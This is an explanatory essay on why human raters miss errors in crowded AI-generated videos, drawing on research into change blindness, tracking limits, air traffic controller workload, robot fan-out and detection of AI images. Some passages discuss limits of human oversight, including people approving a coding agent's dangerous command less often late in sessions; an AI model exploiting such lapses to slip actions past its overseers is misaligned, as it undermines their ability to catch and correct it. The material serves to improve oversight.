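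People sometimes perceive something of an unexpected event even when they say they noticed nothing. *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* (Nartker, Firestone and colleagues, 2025) tested 25,000 people, showing each only one unexpected event. In one experiment, a red line appeared for a fifth of a second while people judged the arms of a cross, and 28.6% said they had noticed nothing unusual. When the experimenters then asked which side the line had been on, 63.6% of these people answered correctly, against 50% by chance. This is the score expected if 27% of them knew the answer and the rest guessed. Other experiments included trials without a line and showed that people tend to say "no" when unsure. Raters may likewise leave some errors unreported because they saw something odd but did not trust the impression enough to mention it.

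Radiologists are a closer comparison to raters, since they inspect images for a living. *Inattentional blindness in medicine* (Hults, Ding et al., 2024) describes a study of MRI scans from 60 patients with known lesions. Radiologists doing a routine reading missed lesions in 21 patients. Two radiologists told to look for that type of lesion found at least one lesion in 55.5 patients on average. Knowing what to look for clearly helped, but Hults and colleagues warn against calling every such miss inattentional blindness. The term applies only if the object is entirely unexpected and unrelated to the person's task. A radiologist knows that a scan may show other problems, and anyone who has spotted one gorilla in an X-ray will look for more.

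By this standard, raters rarely suffer from inattentional blindness, because they know that generated videos contain errors. The gorilla experiment applies only to kinds of error that a rater has never thought of, and only until the rater first sees one. Raters usually divide their attention among errors they expect, so the flicker results are a better guide.

### Why an unchecked scene looks complete

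People don't feel blind to the changes they miss. *Change Blindness* describes a strong impression that vision provides a detailed, stable and complete picture of the world. One reason may be that people quickly summarise a group without examining its members. At a glance, they can judge the average expression of a crowd or how varied its colours are. Psychologists call these summaries ensembles and disagree about whether people need attention to be aware of them.

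A rater who glances at the kitchen sees busy people in blue shirts among steel worktops, and nothing seems to be missing. If one of six blue shirts turns green, the share of blue shirts falls by 17 percentage points, but if one of 20 does, it falls by only five. A rater's summary of the scene should therefore become less sensitive to a single error as the number of entities grows, although the scene looks just as complete. This is an inference, because none of these experiments measured summaries of generated scenes. People also tend to overestimate how many changes they would notice, so a rater's confidence is weak evidence that they checked everything.

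### Changes in generated video

A cut between shots most closely resembles the flicker task, because the whole picture changes at once. Gusev and colleagues describe experiments in which Daniel Simons and Daniel Levin put continuity errors into short films. Viewers missed changes as large as a new lead actor, and even professional editors missed serious errors. In the kitchen, a cook's shirt could change from blue to green across a cut. Cuts also change the camera angle, so the rater has to work out which cook is which before comparing shirts.

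An object that briefly blocks the view can also hide a change in the middle of a shot. Simons and Chabris mention an experiment in which someone stopped a passer-by to ask for directions. While they talked, two people carried a door between the speakers, and a different person took over the conversation behind it. The passer-by often failed to notice. When a cook in a generated video walks behind a shelf and comes out with a different face, the error is of the same kind. A moving camera probably has a similar effect, since everything on the screen shifts and one more movement does not stand out, but none of these experiments used one.

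Viewers can miss a slow change even when nothing hides it. If a cook's shirt turns from blue to green over ten seconds, no two neighbouring frames differ enough to draw attention. Jumping straight from the first frame to the last, with no blank between them, would make the change abrupt. This should work well if the cook and the camera have hardly moved, but badly if everything else in the scene has moved.

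A rater will probably notice a seventh cook who appears in the middle of a quiet shot, but may well miss one who appears during a cut.

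## Judging whether several objects interact correctly

A rater can tell that a cook's shirt has turned green by comparing the cook with how he looked earlier. To tell that a handover or a collision has gone wrong, the rater must keep in mind two entities and the relation between them, and often know what should have happened next.

### Why a relation is harder to check than an object

Suppose one cook passes a cup to another. Both cooks and the cup may look right in every frame, so the rater has to check that the giver lets go only after the receiver has a grip. To do this, the rater must remember what each hand and the cup did over the past second or so. *Design guidelines for animated data visualization based on perceptual capacity limits*, a review of perception research, reports that people can remember the history of only one or two moving objects, such as changes in their colour, size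 or path. They can keep track of about as few identities. One relation between two entities could therefore use up a rater's whole capacity. A rater who concentrates on following the hands may also forget who had the cup, because following positions competes with remembering identities. In experiments, people who were told to concentrate on where objects were got better at that and worse at knowing which object was which.

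Some errors probably take less effort to notice. People expect solid bodies not to pass through one another, and *Electrophysiology Reveals That Intuitive Physics Guides Visual Tracking and Working Memory* (Balaban, Smith and colleagues, 2024) concludes that such expectations affect tracking as it happens. A cup that sinks through a palm may look wrong before the rater has worked out where it should have gone. But the same knowledge could hide other errors. *Reconstructing mental representations of block towers* reports that people's short-term memory of block towers is biased towards physical stability. A rater might likewise remember a plate that hung impossibly far over the edge of a worktop as better supported than it was.

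### Imagining one ball or two

When part of an event is out of sight, people have to imagine it. In *The capacity limits of moving objects in the imagination*, Balaban and Ullman (2025) measured how many moving objects people can imagine at once. They ran nine preregistered experiments with 313 people in total. Some participants watched an animated ball bounce around as if on a racquetball court until it vanished. They then imagined the rest of its motion and estimated when it would hit the ground. Others saw two balls bounce at different rhythms before both vanished.

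Balaban and Ullman compared the answers with two computer models. The parallel model moves both balls forward together, and the serial model moves only one at a time. The models don't differ when there is a single ball. Suppose that two balls would land 1 second and 1.5 seconds after vanishing. Someone who imagines both together should answer about 1 and 1.5 seconds. In the simplest serial case, a person imagines one ball until it lands and then starts on the other, which gives 1 and 2.5 seconds. Someone who keeps switching between the balls would answer too late for both.

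People's estimates matched the true landing time when there was one ball, but the serial model fitted their answers best when there were two. Harvard Gazette's *Researchers uncover surprising limit on human imagination* reports that Balaban and Ullman had expected a limit of three or four. Further experiments ruled out difficulty in giving two responses, random noise and lack of motivation as explanations. For example, paying people for correct answers made no difference. People did much better when both balls stayed visible until they landed.

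Very strong grouping cues reduced people's difficulty in imagining two balls at once but did not remove it, and people did only slightly better when the balls moved in tandem. They also imagined one ball at a time when the balls went out of view behind something, as objects do in real scenes, and when the physics was extremely simple. So if a cook carries a cup and a plate together behind a shelf, the two should be a little easier to imagine than if they moved separately, but still harder than either one alone.

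The experiments averaged about 35 participants each, and Balaban and Ullman say only that the limit is "likely" one object. Their task also required accurate timing. A rater who expects a hidden cup to reappear half a second later than it does might still notice that it came out on the wrong side of the shelf.

### How many variables people can relate

Halford, Baker and colleagues (2005), in *How many variables can humans process?*, studied a limit unrelated to motion, using graphs of statistical interactions, in which the effect of one variable depends on another. For instance, people might prefer fresh cakes to frozen ones, and the preference might be stronger for carrot cake than for chocolate cake, which is a two-way interaction. If the difference between carrot and chocolate also depended on whether the cakes were iced, it would be a three-way interaction.

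Thirty academics and graduate students who were used to this type of data looked at bar graphs of invented results and completed sentences to describe the graphs correctly. Every variable had two values, so a two-way interaction needed four bars, and each further variable doubled the number. Halford and colleagues compared one four-way problem with a pair of three-way problems that had the same total number of bars, to separate the effect of complexity from that of the amount of reading.

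Participants were significantly slower and less accurate with four-way interactions than with three-way ones, and no better than chance with five-way ones. Their confidence fell too. In the University of Queensland's *How much information is too much information?* (2005), Halford recalls participants saying of the four-way problems that "everything fell apart". The researchers concluded that people can relate at most four variables at once.

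They had chosen problems that are hard to split into parts. People usually avoid the limit by splitting a problem or by treating several things as one. *How Much Can Your Mind Keep Track Of?* (2005), a news article about the study, gives the example of a baker who thinks of creaming butter, sugar and egg as a single step. A rater can likewise treat "a cook chopping" as one thing, but may then overlook a hand that isn't holding the knife. Halford also warned that overloaded workers may simplify the task and make the wrong decision. In the hand-over, a rater might check that the cup reaches the second cook but not that the first cook let go.

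Reading graphs takes slow, deliberate reasoning, whereas people see many relations, such as one object resting on another, without reasoning. This result therefore does not set a limit of four cooks. The limit matters more when a rater has to work out whether several things fit together, such as two grips, the position of the cup and the timing of the release.

### What people leave out

One influential theory holds that people predict physical events by running a rough mental simulation, much like the physics in a video game. Simulating every object would take too much effort, so *Partial mental simulation explains fallacies in physical reasoning* (Bass, Smith and colleagues, 2022) proposes that people simulate only the objects that seem relevant to the question.

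Researchers showed 60 people 15 clips, each 0.6 seconds long, of a cannonball flying towards a sphere that was falling towards grass with a hole in it. Each clip stopped before the cannonball could hit or miss. Participants rated how likely the sphere was to end up on the grass, and how likely the cannonball was to hit the sphere and the sphere then to end up on the grass. The second event can't be more likely than the first, because it is one of the ways the first can happen. Yet in four scenes with the sphere over the hole or its edge, people rated the second event 9 percentage points more likely on average.

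The question about the grass doesn't mention the cannonball, so in the model people include it only with probability s:

P(grass) = s × [h × g₁ + (1 − h) × g₀] + (1 − s) × g₀

Here h is the chance of a hit, g₁ is the chance that the sphere lands on the grass after a hit, and g₀ is the chance that it lands there without one. The other question mentions the cannonball, so people always include it and answer h × g₁. Suppose h and g₁ are both 90% and g₀ is 5%. Someone who always includes the cannonball would answer 81.5% for landing on the grass and 81% for a hit and landing on the grass. Bass and colleagues got the best fit with s at 0.87, which lowers the average answer to the first question to 71.6% and leaves the second at 81%.

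Participants could replay the clips as often as they liked, so poor memory is unlikely to explain the error. The model's predictions had a correlation of 0.91 with people's ratings across the 15 scenes, although people also made the error in some scenes where the model predicted little or none.

Ludwin-Peery, Bramley and colleagues (2021), in *Limits on Simulation Approaches in Intuitive Physics*, are more sceptical of mental simulation. In their experiments, people routinely lost track of which object was which and often predicted important events in reverse order. Leaving an object out of a simulation doesn't obviously explain the reversed order. If people don't simulate at all, there is even less reason to expect a rater to have a complete physical picture of a scene.

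Chen, Cheyette and colleagues (2026), in *"Just in Time" World Modeling Supports Human Planning and Reasoning*, studied which objects people include when they imagine how a scene will unfold. They showed 220 people still pictures of a ball above a set of obstacles and asked where it would land. On a third of the trials, they then tested whether people remembered where one obstacle had been. In their model, people move the imagined ball a step, look at what is near it, add any obstacle there to memory, and gradually forget earlier ones. The model's predictions correlated with what people remembered at 0.87.

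In another experiment, the pictures contained a teleporter, which moved the ball from an entrance to an exit. Swapping the entrance and exit changed the ball's path but hardly changed the picture. People identified the correct position 69% of the time for obstacles the ball would hit, but did no better than chance (50%) for obstacles it would miss.

Once Chen and colleagues accounted for the ball's path, the number of obstacles explained little about people's memory. This is some evidence that extra entities do little harm when a rater follows one object that touches only a few others. However, only one object moved, and people knew from the start which one. They also remembered almost nothing about other obstacles, so a rater who follows the cup may not know whether the pan and the knife behaved properly.

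### Checking one pair at a time

A finished video shows the outcome, so raters have much less to imagine than the people in these experiments did. The cup stays visible, and Balaban and Ullman's participants did much better when they could see the balls. Raters who can judge only one relation at a time can also replay the video to check another.

The kitchen with one hand-over had six interactions. Checking each in a separate viewing of a ten-second clip takes a minute. A rater with only 30 seconds can check three of them. If an error is equally likely to be in any of the six, that rater will find it at most half the time. With only three interactions, 30 seconds would be enough to check them all. The limit therefore slows raters down first, and makes them less accurate only when they run out of time or stop early. None of these experiments tested this directly by asking people to judge finished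 videos with increasing numbers of moving objects.

Replaying a video doesn't reveal a contact that happens out of view. If a cook turns away with the cup in his left hand and turns back with it in his right, the rater has to imagine the exchange. When several objects are hidden, the rater can imagine one per viewing, provided the objects don't affect one another. But if the cup and the pan slide behind the same box from opposite sides and both bounce back out, the rater has to judge whether they could have collided there. That depends on where both were at the same moment, which is hard to work out by imagining one object's whole path and then the other's.

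A clip can also be too short to show the outcome. If the last frame shows the pan tipping off the stove, the rater can only predict what happens next, as Bass and colleagues' participants did. People who approve a software agent's command before it runs must also predict its result, although experiments with balls provide little evidence of how well they do it.

### A chain of events in the kitchen

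Suppose a cook turns and nudges the pan with his elbow. The pan slides into the cup, the cup rolls into the plate, and the plate flies off the worktop into another cook's hands. This scene has five entities and four contacts, but only one object moves at a time, so a rater can follow the chain from each object to the next, much as people follow the ball in Chen and colleagues' model. Being limited to imagining one object at a time therefore makes the scene only slightly harder to judge.

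A rater who checks each contact separately can still miss an error that builds up along the chain. Suppose each object's speed after a contact should be proportional to the speed of whatever hit it, and the video makes the pan, the cup and the plate each leave 30% too fast. No single contact looks badly wrong, but the plate flies off about 2.2 times as fast as it should (1.3 × 1.3 × 1.3). To notice this, the rater has to compare the plate's speed with the elbow's, even though the two never touch, and may have forgotten how hard the nudge was by the time the plate moves.

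The plate might instead start moving just before the cup reaches it. A rater who steps through the frames around that contact can see this, but one who watches once at normal speed may remember that the cup hit the plate and the plate flew off. The reversals that Ludwin-Peery and colleagues found make such an error plausible, but they came from predictions, not from judgments of finished videos.

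The question on the rating form may also matter. If it asks only whether the plate moves believably, raters may not think about the cup, the pan and the first cook. If they included each of these with an independent probability of 87%, they would include all three only 66% of the time. But Bass and colleagues can't tell whether everyone sometimes left out the cannonball or a few people always did. If the same 13% of people always leave things out, the other 87% still include all three.

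Chains are harder to judge when they branch. If the pan hits the cup and the knife at once and both slide into the plate, the rater has to follow two objects and judge their combined effect. The rater can do this while both are visible, but if steam hides them, the rater has to imagine both movements at once. The number of entities can therefore be a poor guide to difficulty. Six cooks who each stir their own pan make twelve entities, but a rater can check them one pair at a time, which may be easier than judging this six-entity chain.

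## Air traffic controllers under rising traffic

Air traffic controllers watch many moving aircraft on a radar screen and look for pairs that will come too close, much as a rater looks for cooks who walk through each other. Psychologists have studied controllers for decades, and several experiments compared how well controllers find such pairs in lighter and heavier traffic.

### The controller's task

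Each controller who guides aircraft between airports is responsible for a block of airspace called a sector. *Modelling the Human Air Traffic Controller, Part 1* (Loft, Bolland and colleagues, 2007) defines a conflict as a pair of aircraft that will break both the horizontal and vertical separation limits at the same moment. In the study, these limits were 5 nautical miles (about 9 km) horizontally and 1,000 feet vertically. Two aircraft that pass 2 miles apart on the map are not in conflict if one is 3,000 feet above the other.

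If both aircraft are cruising at the same altitude, the controller only has to predict how far apart they will be where their paths cross. If one is climbing through the other's altitude, the controller also has to work out when the pair will lose and regain horizontal and vertical separation. Loft and colleagues cite research in which the number of these changes helped explain how complex a problem seemed to controllers and how long they spent on it. Controllers also do routine work, such as accepting aircraft from the neighbouring sector and handing them on to the next.

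### Experiments that varied the traffic

Remington, Johnston and colleagues (2000), in *Visual Search in Complex Displays*, ran four experiments in which controllers searched for conflicts. The four conditions differed in whether aircraft followed fixed routes and whether altitude restrictions applied. Within each, the researchers varied the number of aircraft, the time left before the conflict and the angle at which the two aircraft converged. The amount of traffic had a strong effect in all four experiments. With more traffic, controllers have more aircraft to assess, and more of them lie between the two that will conflict.

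Galster and colleagues (2001), in *Air traffic controller performance and workload under mature free flight*, tested a future system in which aircraft keep themselves apart and controllers only monitor them. Controllers watched 11 or 17 aircraft for 30 minutes at a time in a sector with a 50-mile radius. They had to spot conflicts and notice when aircraft changed altitude or speed to avoid them. In the heavier traffic they had trouble doing either in time, and their workload rose. The heavier traffic had 55% more aircraft but almost 150% more possible pairs of aircraft (136, up from 55).

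In *The Effect of Automating Routine Tasks on Air Traffic Controller Conflict Detection*, Claudatos (2018) analysed a simulation with eight retired controllers who had worked for 25 years on average. Each completed four one-hour runs, marking conflicts with a keyboard command but not resolving them. The median number of aircraft on the screen was 12.5 in runs with current traffic and 14.6 in runs with heavier traffic. In half the runs, software took over the routine work.

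| Traffic | Routine work | Conflicts missed | Average warning before separation was lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current | By hand | 5% | 247 s |
| Heavier | By hand | 11% | 304 s |
| Current | Automated | 3% | 259 s |
| Heavier | Automated | 4% | 286 s |

Claudatos concludes that detection became significantly worse in heavier traffic only when controllers had no automated help. The miss rates are consistent with this, but the thesis gives no significance test for them. Each controller faced about ten conflicts per run, so the rise from 5% to 11% is roughly six extra misses across all eight controllers. The only significant difference in detection was that controllers doing the routine work by hand marked conflicts earlier in heavier traffic, which most researchers would count as an improvement. Claudatos suggests that controllers with time to spare may have waited until they were sure.

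The hit rates may also be too high, because a mark meaning "unsure, keep watching" counted as a hit. Without a false alarm rate, nobody can tell whether the controllers became less sensitive to conflicts or just more reluctant to mark them. Conflicts were harder to find in heavier traffic across the experiments, but the results give little basis for estimating how many more conflicts controllers miss with each added aircraft.

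### Why work can grow faster than traffic

Welch, Andrews and colleagues (2007), in *Macroscopic Workload Model for Estimating En Route Sector Capacity*, calculated how much of the controllers' time a given number of aircraft takes up. They divided the work into four types and multiplied how often each task occurs by how long it takes. For a sector with N aircraft, the busy share of the time is:

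G = b + t × N/T + r × N/P + c × B × N²/Q

The first term, b, is background work such as checking weather forecasts, which takes 10% of the controller's time however many aircraft there are. The second is the work of taking over each aircraft and planning its path, which takes t = 15 seconds of the T = 1,200 seconds it spends in the sector. The third is recurring work such as scanning, which takes r = 2 seconds per aircraft every P = 300 seconds. The last is work on conflicts, each of which takes c = 50 seconds. Q is the sector's volume, here 10,000 cubic nautical miles.

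Conflicts rise with the square of the number of aircraft because each aircraft meets others at a rate proportional to their density in the sector, N/Q. For all N aircraft together, the number of meetings is proportional to N × N/Q. Two aircraft meet when one enters an imaginary box around the other that extends 7 nautical miles to either side and 1,000 feet up and down. B is half the volume that one box sweeps through in an hour as its aircraft moves relative to the others, because each meeting involves two aircraft. At an average closing speed of 440 knots, B is about 1,014 cubic nautical miles an hour, which gives 6.5 conflicts an hour with eight aircraft and 26 with 16.

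| Type of work | 8 aircraft | 16 aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Background | 10% | 10% |
| Taking over aircraft | 10% | 20% |
| Recurring | 5% | 11% |
| Conflicts | 9% | 36% |
| Total | 34% | 77% |

When the number of aircraft doubles, controllers are busy for 2.2 times as long and spend four times as long on conflicts. The sector is then close to capacity, because controllers in earlier simulations reported reaching their limit when they were busy about 80% of the time.

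Welch and colleagues compared the model with peak traffic in 455 sectors on three clear days. Only ten sectors exceeded the model's aircraft limit. But most sectors stayed well below their limit, often because demand was low, and aircraft counts do not show which type of work filled the controllers' time.

Welch (2015), in *En Route Sector Capacity Model*, fitted a revised model to a larger data set of about 8,900 daily traffic peaks from 2007. Recurring work, which now included steering and spacing aircraft, took 17 seconds per aircraft every ten minutes, compared with four seconds in the earlier version. In an average sector, recurring work took about five times as long as conflicts, even when the sector was full. Conflicts took the most time only in very small sectors close to their limit. The formula still includes the squared term, but for most controllers work grows roughly in proportion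 to traffic.

Small sectors differ because of density. If a kitchen doubles both its cooks and its floor space, the formula predicts twice as many chance meetings, but if only the number of cooks doubles, it predicts four times as many. So a crowded close-up may take more checking than a wide shot with the same number of entities. But cooks don't wander at random, and most of their interactions are intentional. Both versions of the model also estimate how busy people are, not how many errors they miss.

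### How controllers keep the work manageable

Controllers can use altitude to rule out most pairs of aircraft without working out where they will meet. Suppose 16 aircraft are cruising at eight altitudes at least 1,000 feet apart, with two aircraft at each. Only eight of the 120 possible pairs share an altitude, so only those eight can conflict. Claudatos explains that controllers normally assign odd-numbered altitudes to eastbound aircraft and even-numbered ones to westbound aircraft, which keeps aircraft flying in opposite directions apart.

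Remington and colleagues found that controllers detected conflicts substantially faster when colours showed altitude, as one would expect if they use altitude to narrow the search. *Enhancing Air Traffic Displays via Perceptual Cues* describes an earlier study in which colours also helped people identify aircraft within 1,000 feet of a target aircraft's altitude. Neither result shows that controllers always check altitude first. The shortcut also fails when aircraft change altitude. If one of the 16 aircraft climbs through all eight levels, the controller has to check it against all 15 others. This may partly explain why, in Welch's revised model, recurring work increases by 44% when every aircraft in a sector climbs or descends by more than 2,000 feet.

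Controllers also save time by making rough predictions and leaving a wide margin for error. Loft and colleagues asked 13 experienced controllers and seven trainees whether they would step in when shown pairs of aircraft converging at the same altitude. Everyone stepped in when the aircraft would pass less than 5 miles apart. At greater distances, the experienced controllers stepped in more often than the trainees.

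Loft and colleagues reproduced these choices by assuming that experienced controllers allow for speeds 2% higher or lower than shown, and trainees for only 1%. An aircraft flying at 480 knots covers 80 miles in ten minutes, so a 2% error puts it 1.6 miles ahead of or behind its predicted position. In an older study they cite, only 30% of the aircraft pairs that experts acted on would have broken the separation limits.

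Experienced controllers accept many false alarms so that they miss almost nothing. Some laboratory results make them look worse than they are because the experiments discouraged this caution. Loft and colleagues mention two experiments in which controllers missed 65% and 10% of conflicts, and argue that such rates are unlikely in real work. The controllers had been told to report only pairs that would actually break the limits, and they often lacked their usual prediction tools. Raters may likewise miss more errors if their instructions tell them to report only definite ones.

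When traffic builds up, controllers drop less important tasks and choose simpler solutions. Claudatos describes a simulation in which they looked at aircraft routes less often and spent less time tidying the labels on their screens. They also relied more on altitude changes and less on route changes. An altitude change takes one instruction, but a detour takes two because the controller has to bring the aircraft back on course.

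Some changes in how controllers work under heavy traffic are not deliberate attempts to save effort. In Willems and Truitt (1999), *Implications of Reduced Involvement in En Route Air Traffic Control*, controllers looked at each object for less time in heavier traffic, and they moved between different kinds of object in a less predictable order. Expert observers also thought that the controllers planned ahead and set priorities less well. Endsley and Rodgers (1997), in *Distribution of Attention, Situation Awareness, and Workload*, had 20 working controllers watch replays of 14 real errors and stopped each replay twice to ask what they knew. Under high workload, the controllers seemed to pay less attention to some aircraft in order to keep track of more important information. This makes sense if they choose the right aircraft, but it also makes the chance of catching an error depend on which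 aircraft are involved.

If a sector is still too busy, managers can split it in two and give each half its own team. Suppose they cut the 16-aircraft sector across the direction of flight. Each team then has eight aircraft in half the volume, and each aircraft stays half as long. By the 2007 formula, each team is busy 53% of the time, which relieves the original team, but together the two teams do about 1.4 times as much work as before, because both have background work and every aircraft must be handed over one more time. The total time spent on conflicts stays the same, since the aircraft are as close together as before. Two raters who each watch half of a kitchen would have a similar problem with cooks who walk from one half to the other.

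### What raters have to do without

Raters have no exact equivalent of altitude for ruling out pairs. They could rule out some pairs by depth, since a cook by the back wall cannot touch a pan at the front of the picture. But they have to judge depth by eye, whereas controllers can read each aircraft's altitude as a number on its radar label. The video generator may also get depth wrong. If the cook at the back picks up a cup from the front worktop without reaching for it, a rater who has ruled out that pair will miss the error.

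Kitchens have no fixed routes either, but this may not matter much. Remington and colleagues found that removing fixed routes did virtually no harm to controllers' ability to detect conflicts, and sometimes improved it. Removing altitude restrictions harmed it only slightly. These results count against the idea that controllers cope mainly because traffic is orderly. However, the controllers could presumably still see each aircraft's altitude, so the experiments don't show how well people search for conflicts when they can't quickly rule out pairs of aircraft.

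Controllers also look for only one kind of faulty interaction, a conflict, which is defined by two numerical limits. Raters have to judge grasps, hand-overs and collisions, each by a different and usually unwritten standard. They can't simply copy the controllers' wide safety margins either. An unnecessary change of course uses a little extra fuel, but flagging every doubtful hand-over adds false alarms to the ratings that train the generator.

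### Why many errors happen in light traffic

Endsley and Rodgers cite three studies in which more recorded errors happened under low and moderate workload than under high workload, although one might expect controllers to make most of their mistakes when heavy traffic makes conflicts harder to find. These are operational errors, in which a controller lets an aircraft come closer to another aircraft or an obstacle than the rules allow. They are very rare. In 1993, the American centres that handle traffic between airports recorded 430 errors among about 37 million aircraft, or one for every 86,000.

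Endsley and Rodgers point out that high workload may simply be less common. Suppose sectors are busy 10% of the time, and 30% of errors happen then. Most errors still happen in quieter periods, but a busy hour produces nearly four times as many errors as a quieter one. Controllers could still be catching the same share of conflicts as usual if a busy hour also contains nearly four times as many conflicts. To measure a hit rate, researchers would need to know how many conflicts the controllers caught, which the error records don't include.

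The workload figures are also unreliable. Investigators estimated workload after each error on a five-point scale that was not clearly defined, and most had little or no training in using it. A later study that Endsley and Rodgers describe used the number of aircraft instead. Errors in using the radar display became more common as that number rose. Communication errors were not linked to it, and coordination errors were associated with both unusually light and unusually heavy traffic. Mishearing an instruction has little to do with visual checking, so the display errors are the best comparison for raters. Their increase with traffic fits the experimental results.

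### Watching without acting

Unlike people rating a finished video, air traffic controllers can normally change what happens, and this seems to help them keep track of the traffic. Willems and Truitt had controllers either manage traffic or only monitor it, at moderate and high traffic levels, in four 30-minute simulations. The experimenters phoned them during the simulations with questions about the traffic and measured how quickly they answered. The radar screen stayed on, so the controllers could look up the answers.

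When controllers managed the traffic themselves, they answered questions about the current situation equally quickly in moderate and heavy traffic. When they only monitored heavy traffic, they took about twice as long. They also remembered fewer aircraft positions after monitoring than after managing, and fewer in heavy traffic than in moderate traffic. They noticed that heavy traffic had made them less aware of the situation, but they did not think monitoring had. Monitoring also felt like less work. Raters who find a scene easy to watch may therefore feel they followed it well when they took in little of it.

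The effect on detection is less clear. Claudatos describes an experiment by Metzger and Parasuraman in which controllers found as many conflicts when monitoring as when managing traffic, but took much longer to find them in heavy traffic. A delay matters little to someone rating a finished video, who can finish checking after it ends, but much more to someone who has to stop a robot or software agent before it does damage.

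Automation does not always free people to pay attention to the rest of the scene. In a simulation with 16 controllers, Willems and Heiney found that both heavier traffic and more automation lowered controllers' awareness of the situation (*Decision Support Automation Research in the En Route Air Traffic Control Environment*, 2002). Claudatos's controllers missed fewer conflicts when software did the routine work, but they still had to search for every conflict themselves. The effect may depend on whether automation takes over the distractions or the part of the job that keeps people watching.

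### Long sessions and rare errors

In laboratory tests of vigilance, the ability to keep watching for occasional signals, people usually detect fewer signals as a session goes on. Similarly, the people who tested Anthropic's coding agent refused the dangerous command less often late in a session. They may have grown less attentive or just got into the habit of approving.

Evidence from controllers is thin because the simulations lasted only 30 to 60 minutes. Endsley and Rodgers summarise a study of incidents that controllers and pilots reported voluntarily. Its percentages imply 17 cases in which a controller failed to monitor or notice available information. Distraction explained nine, high workload three, and lapses of vigilance only two. But people whose attention has drifted may not realise it, so voluntary reports probably undercount these lapses.

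People also tend to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, partly because they come to expect nothing and need stronger evidence before they report anything. With a neutral criterion, a rater with a d-prime of 2 catches 84% of errors and wrongly flags 16% of correct items. If errors become rare and the rater's criterion rises to 1, the hit rate falls to 50% and the false alarm rate to 2%, even though the rater can tell good items from bad as well as before. A test in which every second video contains an error could therefore make raters look much better than they are at finding occasional errors.

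Crowding can work against this effect. If each hand-over is equally likely to go wrong, a video with many hand-overs is more likely to contain an error, so raters have more reason to expect one. But each hand-over is still very likely to be correct, which may tempt raters to skip some. Conflicts are not especially rare for controllers, since the 2007 model gives more than six an hour with only eight aircraft. Errors are also common in many generated videos. Rare targets are more of a problem for people who check a very good video generator or an agent that almost always behaves safely.

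### How many robots one person can run

Researchers who study people controlling robots use a measure called fan-out, the number of robots that one operator can keep working. It depends on how long a robot can work acceptably without attention (the neglect time) and how long the operator needs to get it going again (the interaction time):

fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

Suppose a warehouse robot can work alone for 60 seconds and then needs 20 seconds of help. While it works, the operator has time to help three others, so the fan-out is 60/20 + 1 = 4. If the operator also needs five seconds to work out what each robot has been doing, the interaction time is 25 seconds and the fan-out drops to 3.4.

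The simple formula also assumes that both times are constant and that robots need help one at a time. In practice, two robots may need help at once, and one has to wait. The formula also treats the robots as independent, which is a more serious weakness in crowded scenes. If robots share the same aisles, the operator has to check each one against the others before sending it off. If this takes five seconds for every other robot, and we ignore the time for catching up, the interaction time with three robots is 20 + 2 × 5 = 30 seconds, so the fan-out is 60/30 + 1 = 3. A fourth robot would raise the interaction time to 35 seconds, and the operator could no longer keep up. Someone running several AI agents that edit the same files has a similar problem.

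Fan-out also doesn't account for errors that nobody notices. A robot that stops and asks for help is easy to spot, but one that keeps stacking boxes on the wrong shelf seems to need no attention. If the operator counts that time as successful work, the missed error makes the neglect time look longer and the fan-out higher.

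## Experiments on people judging AI images and videos

*Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* (Kamali, Nakamura and colleagues, 2025) found that people recognised AI-generated pictures of groups no less often than AI-generated portraits. People recognised AI images 72.7% of the time for portraits, 77.2% for full-body pictures of one person, 76.2% for groups posing for the camera and 73.4% for candid groups, whose members are busy with each other and their surroundings. If extra entities only made errors harder to notice, the rates for groups should have been lower than for portraits.

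### Recognition by type of scene

The researchers ran the experiment on a public website. Visitors saw one picture at a time, said whether it was real or AI-generated, and then learned the answer. In the main phase, 37,568 people gave 539,749 answers about 599 pictures. Of these, 149 were photographs and 450 came from the image generators Midjourney, Firefly and Stable Diffusion. Combining the rates for AI images and photographs gives a d-prime for each type of scene:

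| Type of scene | AI images recognised | Photographs recognised | d-prime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portrait | 72.7% | 71.1% | 1.16 |
| Full body | 77.2% | 75.5% | 1.44 |
| Posed group | 76.2% | 76.7% | 1.44 |
| Candid group | 73.4% | 74.8% | 1.29 |

People were worst at judging portraits. Kamali and colleagues think this is because portraits have simple poses and blurred backgrounds, which leave less to check, and because many real portraits are retouched. They conclude that accuracy rises with the complexity of the scene. But candid groups, which they consider the most complex type, were harder to judge than posed groups or single full-body figures, so at best accuracy rises with complexity and then falls.

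The differences are small, and the choice of pictures may have affected them. The researchers generated more than 3,000 images and kept those that did not look artificial at first glance. They later made 482 new images from some of the same prompts and kept them all. The hand-picked images were more convincing than 84% of these new ones. The researchers also left out every picture that people judged correctly more than 90% of the time, which removed 68 AI images and four photographs. Pictures other than portraits were especially hard to generate without obvious faults, so this exclusion probably removed more easy group scenes than easy portraits. Without it, the advantage for group scenes might have been larger.

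The four types also differ in more than the number of people. For example, faces are usually smaller in group pictures. The generators date from 2024, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that AI-generated content has become harder to tell from real content since January 2025. The percentages are therefore probably too high for current images, but the differences between scene types may or may not have changed.

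### Finding one error or all of them

A picture of six cooks gives an image generator more chances to make a mistake than a picture of one. Suppose a picture contains k errors, and a person notices each with probability p, independently of the others. Then:

chance of noticing at least one = 1 − (1 − p)^k

chance of noticing all of them = p^k

| Errors in the picture | Chance of noticing each | At least one noticed | All noticed |
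|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 5 | 60% | 99% | 8% |
| 5 | 30% | 83% | 0.2% |
| 5 | 17% | 61% | 0.01% |

Suppose a picture contains one error with a hit rate of 60%, so that 60% of people notice it and recognise the picture as AI-generated. If the picture had five errors, each noticed independently, the hit rate for each could halve to 30% and 83% of people would still recognise the picture. The hit rate could even fall to 17% without making the picture harder to recognise. The results of Kamali and colleagues are therefore compatible with a steep fall in the hit rate as scenes get more crowded, and also with no fall at all.

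A rater needs to find only one error to decide that a picture is AI-generated, but has to find every error when checking all the grasps in a kitchen video or listing faults for someone to correct. If there are five errors and the rater has a 30% chance of noticing each, they will find 1.5 on average and all five about once in 400 attempts.

Some studies of deepfakes (videos in which software has replaced someone's face) use the stricter standard. Hu, Fan and Sim (2025), in *Seeing Through Deepfakes*, count a frame with several faces as correct only if every face in it is judged correctly. Someone who is right about each face 90% of the time would get 59% of frames with five faces right. Their example is a fake video of a fight between Donald Trump, J. D. Vance and Volodymyr Zelenskyy. A viewer who realises that only Trump's face is fake may still believe that the other two fought.

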